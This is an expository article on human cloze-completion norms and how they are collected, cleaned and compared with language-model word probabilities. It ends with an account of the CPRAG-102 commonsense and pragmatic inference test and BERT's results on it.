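# Human cloze norms as a baseline for language models on commonsense and pragmatic inference

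## Cloze probability and language model probability

In a cloze task, people read a text with a word missing and write the word they expect. Psychologists of language use the answers to measure how predictable a word is in its context. AI researchers use the same data as a human baseline for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because these models also work by predicting words. People's answers and a model's predictions can both be expressed as probabilities, but those probabilities are produced in quite different ways.

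In one item from CPRAG-102, a small test for language models, a man complains that he couldn't get the red colour off his face after a woman kissed him. He finally asks her to "stop wearing that ____". The expected word is *lipstick*, and Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, separates two steps in reaching it. Commonsense knowledge tells a reader that red marks after a kiss come from lipstick. Pragmatic inference, which is working out what a speaker means, connects the request to the complaint, so the reader understands that she should stop wearing whatever left the marks. Without that connection, the missing word could be *hat* or *bracelet*. The word *lipstick* doesn't appear earlier in the item, so nobody can get the answer by copying. Ettinger took the item from a 1999 brain-response experiment by Federmeier and Kutas.

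### Where the task came from

Wilson Taylor coined the word *cloze* in 1953, after the Gestalt principle of closure, the tendency to see an unfinished shape as complete. He wanted to measure how readable a text is. Existing formulas relied on features such as sentence length and the number of short words, and Taylor thought they missed what readers already know and expect. He instead deleted words at regular intervals and had readers restore them. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes the canonical version, in which the tester deletes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word from a passage of about 300 words and accepts only the original word as correct. The readers' combined score measures the passage's readability.

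Research on prediction changed what the score measured. Experimenters wrote sentences that broke off before the last word and recorded how often people gave each answer, with no original word to match. In 1984, Kutas and Hillyard, who were studying brain responses to words, defined cloze probability as the proportion of people who use a word to complete a particular sentence. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* gives an example from their early work, a sentence about spreading warm bread that ends in either *butter* or *socks*. *Socks* produces a larger N400, a negative deflection in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The N400 is large by default and shrinks when the context makes the word expected. Michaelov and Bergen (2024), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, cite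 studies in which its size correlates with cloze probability as strongly as .9.

AI researchers use the cloze task both to train language models and to test them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a Google language model, by hiding words in ordinary text and having the model recover them, an objective they describe as inspired by Taylor's task. Researchers can give a model trained this way the psychologists' tests unchanged. Ettinger gives this as a reason for using the tests, because predicting words in context is a language model's natural setting and requires no further training.

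### Counting completions

The cloze probability of a word $w$ in a context $c$ is a count divided by a count:

$$p_{\text{cloze}}(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{number of people who give } w}{\text{number of responses to } c}$$

*Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* (Sterner, Stadler and Knolle, 2026) reports such figures for 619 German sentences. For example, 205 people completed the sentence that translates as "After gardening, she thoroughly washed her ____".

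| Completion | People | Cloze probability | Surprisal (bits) | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hände* (hands) | 190 | .927 | 0.11 | 0.102 |
| *Haare* (hair) | 10 | .049 | 4.36 | 0.213 |
| *Füße* (feet) | 3 | .015 | 6.09 | 0.089 |
| *Finger* (fingers) | 2 | .010 | 6.68 | 0.065 |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, $-\log_2 p$. A word that everyone gives has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word that half the people give has 1 bit, and every further halving adds another bit. Entropy is the average surprisal of the responses to one context, with each word weighted by its probability:

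$$H(c) = -\sum_{i} p(w_i \mid c)\,\log_2 p(w_i \mid c)$$

For the gardening sentence, the last column sums to 0.469 bits. The ten people who wrote *hair* add about twice as much to that total as the 190 who wrote *hands*, because entropy measures disagreement.

Constraint is how strongly a context points to one word. The usual measure is the highest cloze probability, here .927. In "The little spider hid under the ____" the most popular answer is *bed* at .230, followed by *table* at .115 and *couch* at .100. The entropy is 4.378 bits, about what 21 equally popular answers would produce. Sterner and colleagues also treat entropy as a measure of constraint, and across their sentences it falls steeply as the top cloze probability rises. But entropy also depends on how the other answers are distributed. If the fifteen people who didn't write *hands* had each written a different word, the top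 cloze probability would still be .927, but the entropy would be 0.66 bits.

A low cloze probability can therefore mean either that a word fits poorly or that other words fit well too. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a study of how people and models retrieve words, includes the sentence "James had to see his doctor about his ____", where *rash* has a cloze probability of .09. *Rash* is a good ending, but it scores low because *back*, *leg* and *cough* are good endings too, whereas *bracelet* scores low in the lipstick item because it doesn't fit. A test that contrasts good completions with bad ones needs high-constraint contexts if the good ones are to score high.

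A word that nobody gives has a cloze probability of zero, and because zero has no logarithm, the word has no surprisal. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, avoid this by adding one to every word's count and a larger constant to the number of responses. They chose 200 for the constant because it gave the best fit to reading times, though other values did almost as well. The correction is harmless for ranking words, but it can change their probabilities drastically. On the German item, it would cut *hands* from .927 to .47.

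### How a language model assigns a probability

A language model takes a context and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for", where their example model assigns a probability of .44 to *all*, .33 to *the* and .15 to *your*.

A language model predicts tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but words in other languages are more often split into several. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

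For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, or logit. Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models*, a course notebook, walks through the next step, in which the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ as the score of token $t_i$ and $K$ as the size of the vocabulary,

$$p(t_i \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives .936, .047 and .017. These resemble the figures for *hands*, *hair* and *feet*, but they aren't based on people's answers. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 105, 102 and 101 would give the same result. An exponential is always positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, as Pimentel and Meister (2024) point out in *How to Compute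 the Probability of a Word*. A model therefore has a surprisal for *bracelet* even if no person ever wrote it.

When a word consists of several tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the model's probability for the whole string is a product:

$$p(s_1 \dots s_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) gives the same formula for most modern models. Converting token probabilities into word probabilities takes some care. Nair and Oh use the example of *carpet*, split into *car* and *pet*. Suppose the token *car* has a probability of .10, and *pet* has a probability of .30 after *car*. Then *carpet* has a probability of .03. But the .10 for *car* covers both the word *car* and every longer word that starts with that token. The probability of the word *car* alone is .10 multiplied by the probability that a new word begins right after it.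 If that probability is .60, the word *car* has a probability of .06.

Pimentel and Meister show that many published studies skipped this step. The error affects models whose tokens mark where a word begins, such as the GPT family. The full correction also divides by the probability that a new word begins at the gap. When they redid two earlier analyses with the correct formula, the measurements changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same.

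Ettinger avoided the problem by dropping every item whose expected word was not a single token for BERT. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) scores only the first token of each human answer, which is the whole answer about half the time. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____", people's top answers are *hive*, *swarm* and *bee*. The top five from Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model, include *swarm* and *bee* but also the fragments *h* and *was*, presumably the beginnings of *hive* and *wasp*. Scoring only the first token counts all the probability of *h* toward *hive*, including the share that belongs to other words starting with the same token.

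### Left-to-right and masked models

Models also differ in how much of the text they use to make a prediction. A left-to-right model, also called causal or autoregressive, predicts each token from only the preceding ones. Most language models in use today are left-to-right. A masked model such as BERT predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 per cent of the tokens in their training text for prediction and replaced most of those with a special mask token. Taylor's readers, like a masked model, had text before and after each blank, while people who complete the beginning of a sentence have only the preceding text, like a left-to-right model.

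When the gap comes at the very end of the text, a masked model has almost no context to its right, and Ettinger built the tests around final words to suit both masked and left-to-right models. Some differences remain. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) got next-word predictions from the masked model RoBERTa by adding a mask token to the end of an unfinished sentence, which differs slightly from how the model was trained. Michaelov and Bergen used only left-to-right models, partly because these give well-defined probabilities to words of several tokens.

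A model's surprisal for a word is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the word instead of its cloze probability. Psycholinguists care about surprisal because of Hale (2001) and Levy's (2008) theory that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to the habit of treating surprisal from different models as interchangeable. The formula is the same for every model, but the probability depends on the model's design, so any comparison with people is a comparison with a particular model.

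A model's cloze probability also depends on how it is measured, so a single model can have more than one candidate value. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) takes word probabilities directly from the logits and also after a prompt containing the instructions that human participants received. It also compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, to see whether that training shifts the predictions.

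### A share of people and a weight in one system

For the gardening sentence, .927 means that 190 of 205 people wrote *hands*. We don't know how sure any of them was, because each gave only one word. All 205 might have leaned towards *hands* to the same degree, with each response a sample from that person's subjective distribution, an idea Nair and Oh connect with work by Smith and Levy from 2011. Or 190 people might have thought only of *hands* and the other fifteen only of another word, which would produce the same table. People might also report only their favourite word, in which case the figure can badly overstate their confidence. For example, if every member of a group gave *hands* a weight of .4 and *hair* .3, all of them would write *hands*, and its cloze probability would be 1.

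A model's .927 is a probability assigned by one system, and it stays the same when the same model is run on the same context again. It is in some sense a population figure, because the model learned from text by an enormous number of writers, but both the population and the task differ from those in a cloze study. The training text shows how writers continued their own sentences when they had something to say, which needn't match what volunteers type when a researcher gives them half a sentence and asks for the rest.

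Researchers can make cloze and model probabilities more comparable. With 205 respondents, the smallest cloze probability above zero is 1/205, or about .005, while a model can distinguish far smaller probabilities. Nair and Oh remove this difference by sampling as many words from GPT-2 as there were human responses and counting how often each word occurs. A model that assigns *hands* a probability of .927 would produce it about 190 times in 205 draws, give or take four. The resulting counts have the same form as human cloze norms, but all 205 responses come from one model rather than from 205 people.

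Jacobs and Grobol adjust the model's probabilities differently. Human shares add up to 1 over the answers people gave, whereas the model divides the same total among all its tokens. Some of these are word fragments, and others are words, such as adjectives, that come before the noun. A smaller Pythia model ranks *new* third in the bee sentence, which is reasonable because the sentence need not end with the next word. Jacobs and Grobol therefore divide the model's probability for each human answer by the sum of its probabilities for all the human answers. If a model gave *hands* .40 and the other three German answers .10 between them, *hands* would rise to .80. Fragments and adjectives then no longer count against the model, but neither does nonsense, since *hands* would still get .80 if the model put the other half of its probability on words no person would write.

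## Norming studies: how human completions are collected, cleaned and counted

A norming study collects completions for a set of sentences so that researchers know how predictable each ending is before they use the sentences in an experiment. Bloom and Fischler (1980) published an early set, gathered from undergraduates, in *Completion norms for 329 sentence contexts*, hoping that shared materials would make experiments easier to compare. MuSe, the German database with the gardening and spider sentences, is a recent example that documents its steps in detail. The English norms AI researchers use most are from Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020), *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*.

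### Sentences and people

A norming study starts with stems, which are sentences without their last word. Sterner and colleagues wrote 619 of them in everyday German, 3 to 14 words long, each meant to end in a single noun. Peelle and colleagues started from 615 target words. For each word, they tried to write at least two stems that would make it predictable and two that wouldn't.

Small details of a stem steer people's answers. Angulo-Chavira, Castellón-Flores and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence-final completion norms for 2925 Mexican Spanish sentence contexts*, give the example "In winter, my grandmother knitted me a ____". Winter, grandmothers and knitting all suggest a sweater, and the Spanish article *un* rules out feminine and plural nouns. If the speaker goes to the mall in winter to buy something, the answer could be wine, a cellphone or a cake. Writers aren't very good at judging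 how strongly a stem constrains the answer. The team expected 1,266 of its stems to have a top cloze probability above .70, and only 965 did.

The people who complete the stems should not take part in the main experiment, because they would have already thought about the sentences. In a reading study that Nair and Oh reanalysed, about 90 people completed each sentence and 216 other people read the finished versions.

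Sterner and colleagues recruited 232 people through university departments, social media and word of mouth, and excluded one for leaving more than 20 per cent of the trials blank. The remaining 231 included 178 women and had an average age of about 26. Peelle and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid 75 cents for each list of 50 stems. They kept 303 native English speakers aged 21 to 72 and collected 326,673 responses, at least 100 for every stem. Participants could complete as many of the 62 lists as they liked, and the average was 21, or more than a thousand answers per person. Each stem's answers come from different people, but the same few hundred people recur throughout the norms, so one person's habits can affect many sentences.

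Norms also depend on who completes the sentences. *Not that cloze*, a study of speakers with different language backgrounds, found that the constraint of a sentence varies with the language and with the speaker's dominant language. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues found almost no difference between Mexico and Spain in average cloze probability on 45 shared sentences (.54 and .55). Individual sentences can still differ a lot. A computer is a *computadora* in Mexico and an *ordenador* in Spain, so a sentence that ends in that word needs separate norms for each country.

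### What participants are asked to do

Peelle and colleagues asked participants for "the first word that comes to mind, not the most interesting response". Participants in the MuSe study had to answer as quickly and intuitively as possible. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues instead asked for the word that best completed the sentence and allowed 15 seconds. Asking for the first word favours whatever a person retrieves fastest, while asking for the best or most likely word encourages the person to compare several candidates.

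None of these teams tried both wordings on the same sentences, so we can't tell from their data how much the wording matters. The Mexican team came closest when it compared its norms for 1,525 translated sentences with the original norms from other languages. The average cloze probability was .56 in both, which is mildly reassuring, although the language changed along with the instruction.

Most studies take one response per person. Frade, Santi and Raposo (2023), in *Filling the gap*, tested what this leaves out by asking 160 Portuguese students for up to three words per stem. Among first responses to "Every day the grandmother waters her ____", *plants* had a cloze probability of .74 and *flowers* only .17. Across all responses, 20 of the 23 people who completed this stem wrote *plants* and 20 wrote *flowers*.

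Counting all three responses from each person lowers cloze probabilities, because each word's count is divided by a larger total. If everyone gives three different words, no word can score above .33. Across the Portuguese stems, the average top cloze probability was .58 for first responses and .33 for all responses combined. A cloze probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the study counted first responses or all of them.

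MuSe can also be used to compare reading with listening. Ninety-eight people read the stems and typed an ending. Another 133 heard the stems, spoke their ending within 3.5 seconds and then typed what they had said. For the 246 stems that both groups completed, the groups' top cloze probabilities correlated at .95 and their entropies at .96. Listeners' entropy was 0.31 bits higher on average, and their top cloze probability was .02 lower. Sterner and colleagues considered the results similar enough to merge the two groups.

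### Cleaning and merging the responses

To clean MuSe, Sterner and colleagues checked 87,428 responses by hand. They corrected the spelling and discarded 645 responses that were blank or longer than one word and 987 that were ungrammatical, but kept 99 proper nouns and 47 invented words. They labelled 2,175 responses as singular or plural variants of another answer and counted them under the more common form. For example, they counted *streets* as *street* in "Many children ran through the ____". The labels remain in the published data, so other researchers can undo any of these choices.

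Peelle and colleagues also corrected responses by hand, because dictionary software missed too many errors. One person completed a sentence about a hunter and antlers with *deet*, which the team changed to *deer*. They made 3,334 such replacements, which changed only about 1 per cent of the responses but affected more than half of the sentences.

Some cleaning decisions go beyond correcting errors. Frade and colleagues removed real words that made no sense in context, such as *sister* after "Mom asked him for help slicing the ____". In their first experiment, this rule removed only 39 of 8,135 responses, too few to affect the popular answers. The rule matters more for estimating the cloze probability of a nonsensical completion, because it deletes the responses that could raise that probability above zero.

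Synonyms are the hardest case. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues merged *carro* and *coche*, two Spanish words for a car, because they wanted to measure how strongly a sentence points to a concept. Merging them would be a mistake in a study of word choice. The team published raw, spelling-corrected and merged versions of the data so users can choose.

The bee sentence shows how much a cloze probability can depend on which responses are counted together. In the norms from Peelle and colleagues, the cloze probabilities after "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____" are .43 for *hive*, .08 for *nest* and .04 for *beehive*. The team counted *bee hive* and *behive* as spellings of *beehive* but kept *beehive* separate from *hive*. The table shows the figures recalculated from the published proportions under two other rules.

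| Scoring rule | Cloze probability of *hive* | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| *Hive*, *beehive* and *nest* separate (as published) | .43 | 2.66 |
| *Beehive* counted as *hive* | .47 | 2.46 |
| *Beehive* and *nest* counted as *hive* | .55 | 2.14 |

All three rules are defensible. The proportions give the published entropy of 2.66 bits only if a blank response counts as another answer. Without the blank, the entropy is 2.60 bits. Sterner and colleagues drop blanks before they count, so entropies from the two databases aren't strictly comparable. A language model gives *hive* and *beehive* separate probabilities, so a researcher who merges the human answers has to add up the model's probabilities in the same way before comparing the two.

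### Sampling error and the resolution limit

Once the responses are clean, cloze probabilities are simple proportions, and they have the sampling error of any proportion. For a cloze probability $p$ based on $n$ people, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 responses, a cloze probability of .74 has a standard error of about .044, so the share in the population the participants represent could plausibly lie between about .65 and .83. For *hive* the standard error is .05, less than half of the .12 difference between the strictest and loosest scoring rules above. More participants would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't settle whether to count *nest* as *hive*.

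The formula fails for a word that nobody gives, because it returns an error of zero. A better approach is to ask how common a word could be and still not turn up. If a share $p$ of the population would give the word, the chance that none of $n$ participants gives it is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = .03$ and $n = 100$ that chance is about 5 per cent, so zero responses out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about .03. The limits vary a lot between norming studies:

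| Norms | Responses per sentence | Standard error at .74 | Highest plausible rate after zero responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frade and colleagues, one response each | about 30 | .080 | .095 |
| Angulo-Chavira and colleagues | about 55 | .059 | .053 |
| Peelle and colleagues | about 100 | .044 | .030 |
| MuSe, best-covered sentences | 205 | .031 | .015 |

Below these limits, cloze norms can't separate a slightly unusual word from an absurd one. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) gives this as a reason researchers have turned to language models. Nair and Oh found that model probabilities predict reading times better than cloze counts do, partly because cloze counts are coarse.

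Larger samples would lower the limit, but reducing it from .03 to .001 takes about 3,000 responses per sentence. At the rate Peelle and colleagues paid, payments to participants for all 3,085 sentences would rise from about $4,900 to about $139,000.

### How many responses entropy needs

Entropy is more sensitive to sample size than a single cloze probability is. Small samples miss rare answers, so their entropy is too low on average and rises as more people respond. Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026), in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, measured how many responses it takes for entropy to level off. They used all 3,085 English sentences and the 476 German sentences in MuSe that had at least 100 responses.

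For each sentence, they shuffled the responses into 1,000 random orders. In each order they added the responses one at a time, recalculating the entropy each time. They then averaged the 1,000 curves and looked for the point where the average changed by less than 0.005 bits per response, measured over five steps, and stayed below that rate for at least three steps in a row. They call this a bootstrap, although a standard bootstrap draws responses with replacement and this procedure only reorders them.

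The averaging is essential because a single response can noticeably change the entropy. In the team's invented example, 100 people complete "She likes her tea with milk and ____". If 82 write *sugar*, 12 *honey* and 6 *stevia*, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. One more person writing *lemon* would raise it by 0.07 bits, while one more writing *sugar* would lower it by about 0.01.

About 98 per cent of the sentences in each language reached the criterion, and 90 per cent had done so after 111 responses in German and 81 in English. Predictable sentences, with an entropy below 1 bit, needed an average of 19 responses in German and 21 in English. Sentences above 2.5 bits needed 87 in German and 67 in English. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues conclude that about 100 responses are generally enough in English and about 120 in German, and suggest that researchers keep collecting responses to less predictable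 sentences until the entropy settles. They take this difference between the languages as a reason to norm each one separately, but the databases also differ in their sentences, participants and cleaning rules, any of which could contribute.

These numbers are useful for planning, but a "stable" estimate can still be too low, because the criterion measures only how fast the estimate is rising, and a slow rise can continue for a long time. To a first approximation, the shortfall in an entropy estimate is proportional to $1/n$, so it equals the current slope multiplied by $n$. The estimate for a sentence that meets the criterion at 20 responses is therefore still about 0.1 bits too low, and the estimate for one that meets it at 87 is about 0.4 bits too low. The same bias may explain part of the difference between listeners and readers in MuSe, because the listeners supplied more responses per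 sentence. A real study also collects its responses in only one order, so its estimate has random error that the average of 1,000 orders hides.

### Entropy from people and from models

Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the human entropies. They used two methods with their strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in 2024). First, they took the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, the most that OpenAI's interface provides, and rescaled them to add up to 1. Second, they had the model complete each sentence 100 times and counted the answers, as in a norming study. For both methods, they told the model to simulate 100 people of different backgrounds and ages, and they tried two prompts. One asked what word someone might use, and the other listed rules for returning exactly one plausible word. They gave the older models only the unfinished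 sentence and used their 70 most likely predictions.

The table gives error and agreement for each language. Error is the average distance, in bits, between model and human entropy. Agreement is a concordance coefficient. It is 1 when every model value equals the human value and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if the model's values are consistently too high or too low.

| Model and method | English error | English agreement | German error | German agreement |
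|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (English and German versions) | 1.71 | .23 | 1.89 | .27 |
| RoBERTa (English), GottBERT (German) | 1.32 | .32 | 1.56 | .33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.04 | .47 | 1.46 | .32 |
| GPT-4o, probabilities, question prompt | 0.88 | .41 | 1.30 | .48 |
| GPT-4o, probabilities, rules prompt | 1.59 | .23 | 1.83 | .33 |
| GPT-4o, sampled, question prompt | 1.23 | .34 | 1.56 | .42 |
| GPT-4o, sampled, rules prompt | 0.98 | .51 | 1.05 | .69 |

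GPT-4o has the best score in every column, but only with the right prompt. In English, Llama 2, a much smaller model, beats two of the four GPT-4o set-ups on both measures. Changing the prompt shifted GPT-4o's sampled English entropies from 1.06 bits too high on average to 0.61 bits too low. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities directly when numerical accuracy matters most and sampling when the spread of answers matters more. The English results support that advice, but in German, sampling with the rules prompt gave both the smallest error and the best agreement.

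An error of 1 bit is large, equal to the difference between four equally popular answers and eight. Some of it comes from the method. Twenty tokens can't have an entropy above 4.32 bits, and the German spider sentence, at 4.378 bits, exceeds that. The team also merged singular and plural forms in the human data, while the cleaning they describe for model output merges only differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. If a model produces both *street* and *streets*, its entropy is higher than it would be under the rules used for the human data.

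Other errors are harder to blame on scoring. After "The mother was against swearing, calling it a ____", 86 per cent of people wrote *sin*, while GPT-4o's most frequent answer appeared in only 23 per cent of its samples. After "The elite country club was luxurious and ____", GPT-4o wrote *exclusive* 96 per cent of the time, while people's most common answer, *expensive*, accounted for only 26 per cent of theirs. Matching human entropy wouldn't guarantee the right words, because entropy depends only on how the probabilities are spread. A model could have exactly the human entropy while giving *crime* the share that people give *sin*.

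### Could models replace the participants?

Some psycholinguists think models should replace the cloze task. Nair and Oh trace this view to studies in which model surprisal predicted reading difficulty better than cloze surprisal did. Models are also cheaper, and they can estimate probabilities too small to measure with a hundred participants. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) add that psychologists have always collected ratings without knowing how the brain produces them, and that for many purposes a measure only needs to predict well. In their test on English word familiarity, model ratings correlated at .8 with human ratings, and at .9 after the team fine-tuned the models on some of the human data.

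That result doesn't carry over directly to cloze norms. A familiarity norm is an average rating, so a model can match it by giving one good answer per word, whereas a cloze norm records how people's answers differ. Conde and colleagues say it is unclear whether models can capture individual differences, or how to analyse 100 answers from the same model. One answer from a model may be closer to the average of many people's answers than to a single participant's.

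A model's success in predicting one kind of norm is also weak evidence that it will predict another. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) tested whether models could predict how memorable words and sentences are, and without further training their predictions were uncorrelated with the human data. Training on a few hundred human examples generally made them correlate, so a model could reduce the number of participants needed but not replace them entirely. More capable models don't necessarily produce better norms either, since Conde and colleagues got worse norms from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o.

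Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reject the idea of simulated participants more broadly. When they made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions, model and human answers diverged. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. The finding is worrying for cloze research because experimenters often compare stems that differ by only a few words. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, studied completions directly and found that models reliably underestimate the probabilities of people's answers.

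Both sides agree that researchers should check model norms against human ones, but this is getting harder. Peelle and colleagues put their norms online in 2020, so a newer model may have been trained on them and could reproduce them without being able to predict people's answers to new sentences. For this reason, Conde and colleagues recommend testing on newly collected data. But online participants can now ask a chatbot for their answers. The researchers suggest checking whether a participant's responses resemble a popular chatbot's more than they resemble other people's. Using a chatbot would have been difficult for MuSe's listeners, who had 3.5 seconds to speak.

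Conde and colleagues conclude that model norms should add to human norms rather than replace them, and that researchers shouldn't rely on a model's rating of an item that no person has rated. The last step of their own procedure, however, uses the trained model to rate words that have no human data. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphors, keeps people as the subjects of the experiment and lets models help with the ratings that researchers need to prepare it.

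Dividing the work this way makes sense for cloze norms used to choose materials. A model could have flagged some of the Mexican stems that turned out less predictable than their writers expected, before anyone paid participants to complete them. The same division makes no sense when the norms are the standard for judging a language model, because a model's agreement with another model's completions doesn't measure its agreement with people.

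## A controlled test of commonsense and pragmatic inference: CPRAG-102

CPRAG-102, the test that includes the lipstick item, measures language models against human completions. It has 34 two-sentence contexts, each with one word that people expected and two wrong words that almost nobody wrote. Federmeier and Kutas wrote the contexts for a 1999 experiment on how the brain responds to unexpected words.

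### The brain-response experiment

Federmeier and Kutas recorded people's brain activity while they read pairs of sentences. The first sentence set up a situation, and the second ended in one of three words. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* gives the example of making a hotel look more like a tropical resort by planting rows of *palms*, *pines* or *tulips* along the driveway. *Palms* is the expected completion. The other two are wrong, but *pines* belongs to the same category as *palms*, trees, while *tulips* does not.

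In these materials, the expected words have an average cloze probability of .74, compared with .004 for the same-category words and .001 for the different-category words. The two kinds of unexpected word look the same in a norming study of ordinary size, because a word that four people in a thousand would write gets no responses from a sample of 100 about two-thirds of the time.

Both kinds of wrong word produced a larger N400 than the expected word, but the response to *pines* was smaller than the response to *tulips*. Federmeier and Kutas attributed this difference to how memory stores categories. On their account, a category is a set of related features, and its members share many of them, so a reader who expects *palms* already has in mind features that pines also have, such as a trunk and leaves.

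The effect also depended on how strongly the context led readers to expect a particular word. When that expectation was stronger, the same-category word produced a smaller N400, even though it made less sense there than in a weaker context. If the N400 measured only how well a word fits, it should have been larger. The result makes more sense if readers had begun to prepare for the expected word before they saw the ending.

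Language models show a similar pattern. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (2022) compared wrong words related to the most likely continuation with unrelated wrong words. In all but one case, involving BERT, the models assigned lower surprisal to the related words, in line with human N400s. Word prediction alone can therefore produce the effect, though this doesn't show that the brain produces it in the same way. It also means that a model could rank *pines* above *tulips* while still ranking *palms* above both.

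### Turning the experiment into a model test

Ettinger looked for experiments in which cloze probabilities and N400s diverged. Their sentences contain information that people use in a cloze task but that has little effect on the N400. A model that does not use this information should make recognisable mistakes. In the lipstick item, for example, it might predict *mascara* because that is also make-up.

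Since the two human measures disagree, one of them has to be the standard. Ettinger chose cloze probability as "the best available gold standard" for human prediction. People in a cloze task usually have no time limit, so they can use everything in the context, while the N400 reflects an early stage of processing. Cloze responses are therefore the sensible target if the aim is to find out what a model knows. This argument is weaker when people are told to write the first word that comes to mind, because those who follow the instruction won't use the extra time.

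The test measures which information a model can use when it assigns probabilities to words. Ettinger says explicitly that it isn't meant to show whether models process language the way people do. A model could predict *lipstick* in a way no human brain does and still pass. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses psycholinguistic materials for a similar purpose, taking the sentences but not the N400 data. Cloze probabilities are not true probabilities over a whole vocabulary, so Ettinger compares them with a model's probabilities only loosely.

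Ettinger started with the 40 contexts that Federmeier and Kutas had made available and dropped six because the expected word was not a single token for BERT. Each of the remaining 34 has three possible endings, which makes 102 pairs of context and word and gives the test its name. But a model reads only 34 different contexts, and every accuracy score is out of 34. For a couple of items, Ettinger also replaced a wrong word that BERT's vocabulary lacked with another from the same category, and nobody had recorded brain responses to the replacements. The average of .74 is for the original study's full set of materials, which includes more than these 34 contexts.

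The contexts are useful as a test partly because the second sentence reveals little about the missing word by itself. "There was nothing he enjoyed more than a good game of ____" could end in almost any game, and only the first sentence, in which the man scores a touchdown, points to *football*. The contexts also never contain the answer. Ettinger contrasts this with LAMBADA, a 2016 test in which models predict the last word of a passage. More than 80 per cent of LAMBADA's passages contain the answer earlier in the text, so a model can often succeed by picking a word it has already read.

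The same word can also play different roles in different items. *Monopoly* is a wrong ending for the touchdown item but the right one for an item about a boy who puts a second house on Park Place. *Baseball* is wrong in both, but it belongs to the same category as the answer only in the touchdown item. A model that simply preferred common words would gain little, because a word that is right in one context is often wrong in another.

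### How BERT did

Ettinger tested two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). Both date from 2018 and are very small by current standards, so their scores are now of historical interest.

| Result | BERT-base, contexts out of 34 | BERT-large, contexts out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected word is the model's first choice | 8 (23.5%) | 12 (35.3%) |
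| Expected word is among its first five choices | 18 (52.9%) | 18 (52.9%) |
| Expected word is more probable than both wrong words | 25 (73.5%) | 27 (79.4%) |
| Expected word is more probable by over .01 | 15 (44.1%) | 20 (58.8%) |

The first two rows show a harder test, because the model has to find the expected word among 30,000 tokens. In the third, it only has to rank three words, and guessing would get about 11 of the 34 contexts right. BERT-large preferred the expected word in 27 contexts but had it among its top five choices in only 18. So in at least nine contexts, it ranked the expected word above both wrong ones but below at least five other words.

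The last row counts a context as correct only if the model preferred the right word by more than .01. Ettinger considered this margin very generous, given an average human gap of about .74. Even so, BERT-base had ten fewer correct contexts with the margin, and BERT-large had seven fewer.

Ettinger then checked whether BERT could get the answers from simpler cues. One version of the test shuffled the words of the first sentence, which destroys the message but keeps the vocabulary. Another cut the second sentence down to the two words before the gap, so the lipstick item ended in "wearing that ____". A third version did both. The table gives the percentage of contexts in which BERT found the expected word. Results for the shuffled versions are averages over 100 random word orders.

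| Version of the context | BERT-base, first choice | BERT-large, first choice | BERT-base, first five | BERT-large, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| First sentence shuffled | 14.1 | 17.4 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| Second sentence cut | 14.7 | 17.6 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Both | 8.1 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 21.3 |

Each change lowered accuracy considerably, so BERT was using both word order and the more distant parts of the text. But with both changes made, its top five predictions still included the expected word in about seven contexts. Many of the contexts where BERT still succeeded after a change contain a word closely tied to the answer, such as *checkmate* for *chess*, *touchdown* for *football* and *stone-washed* for *jeans*. Ettinger concludes that some of BERT's success may come from such associations.

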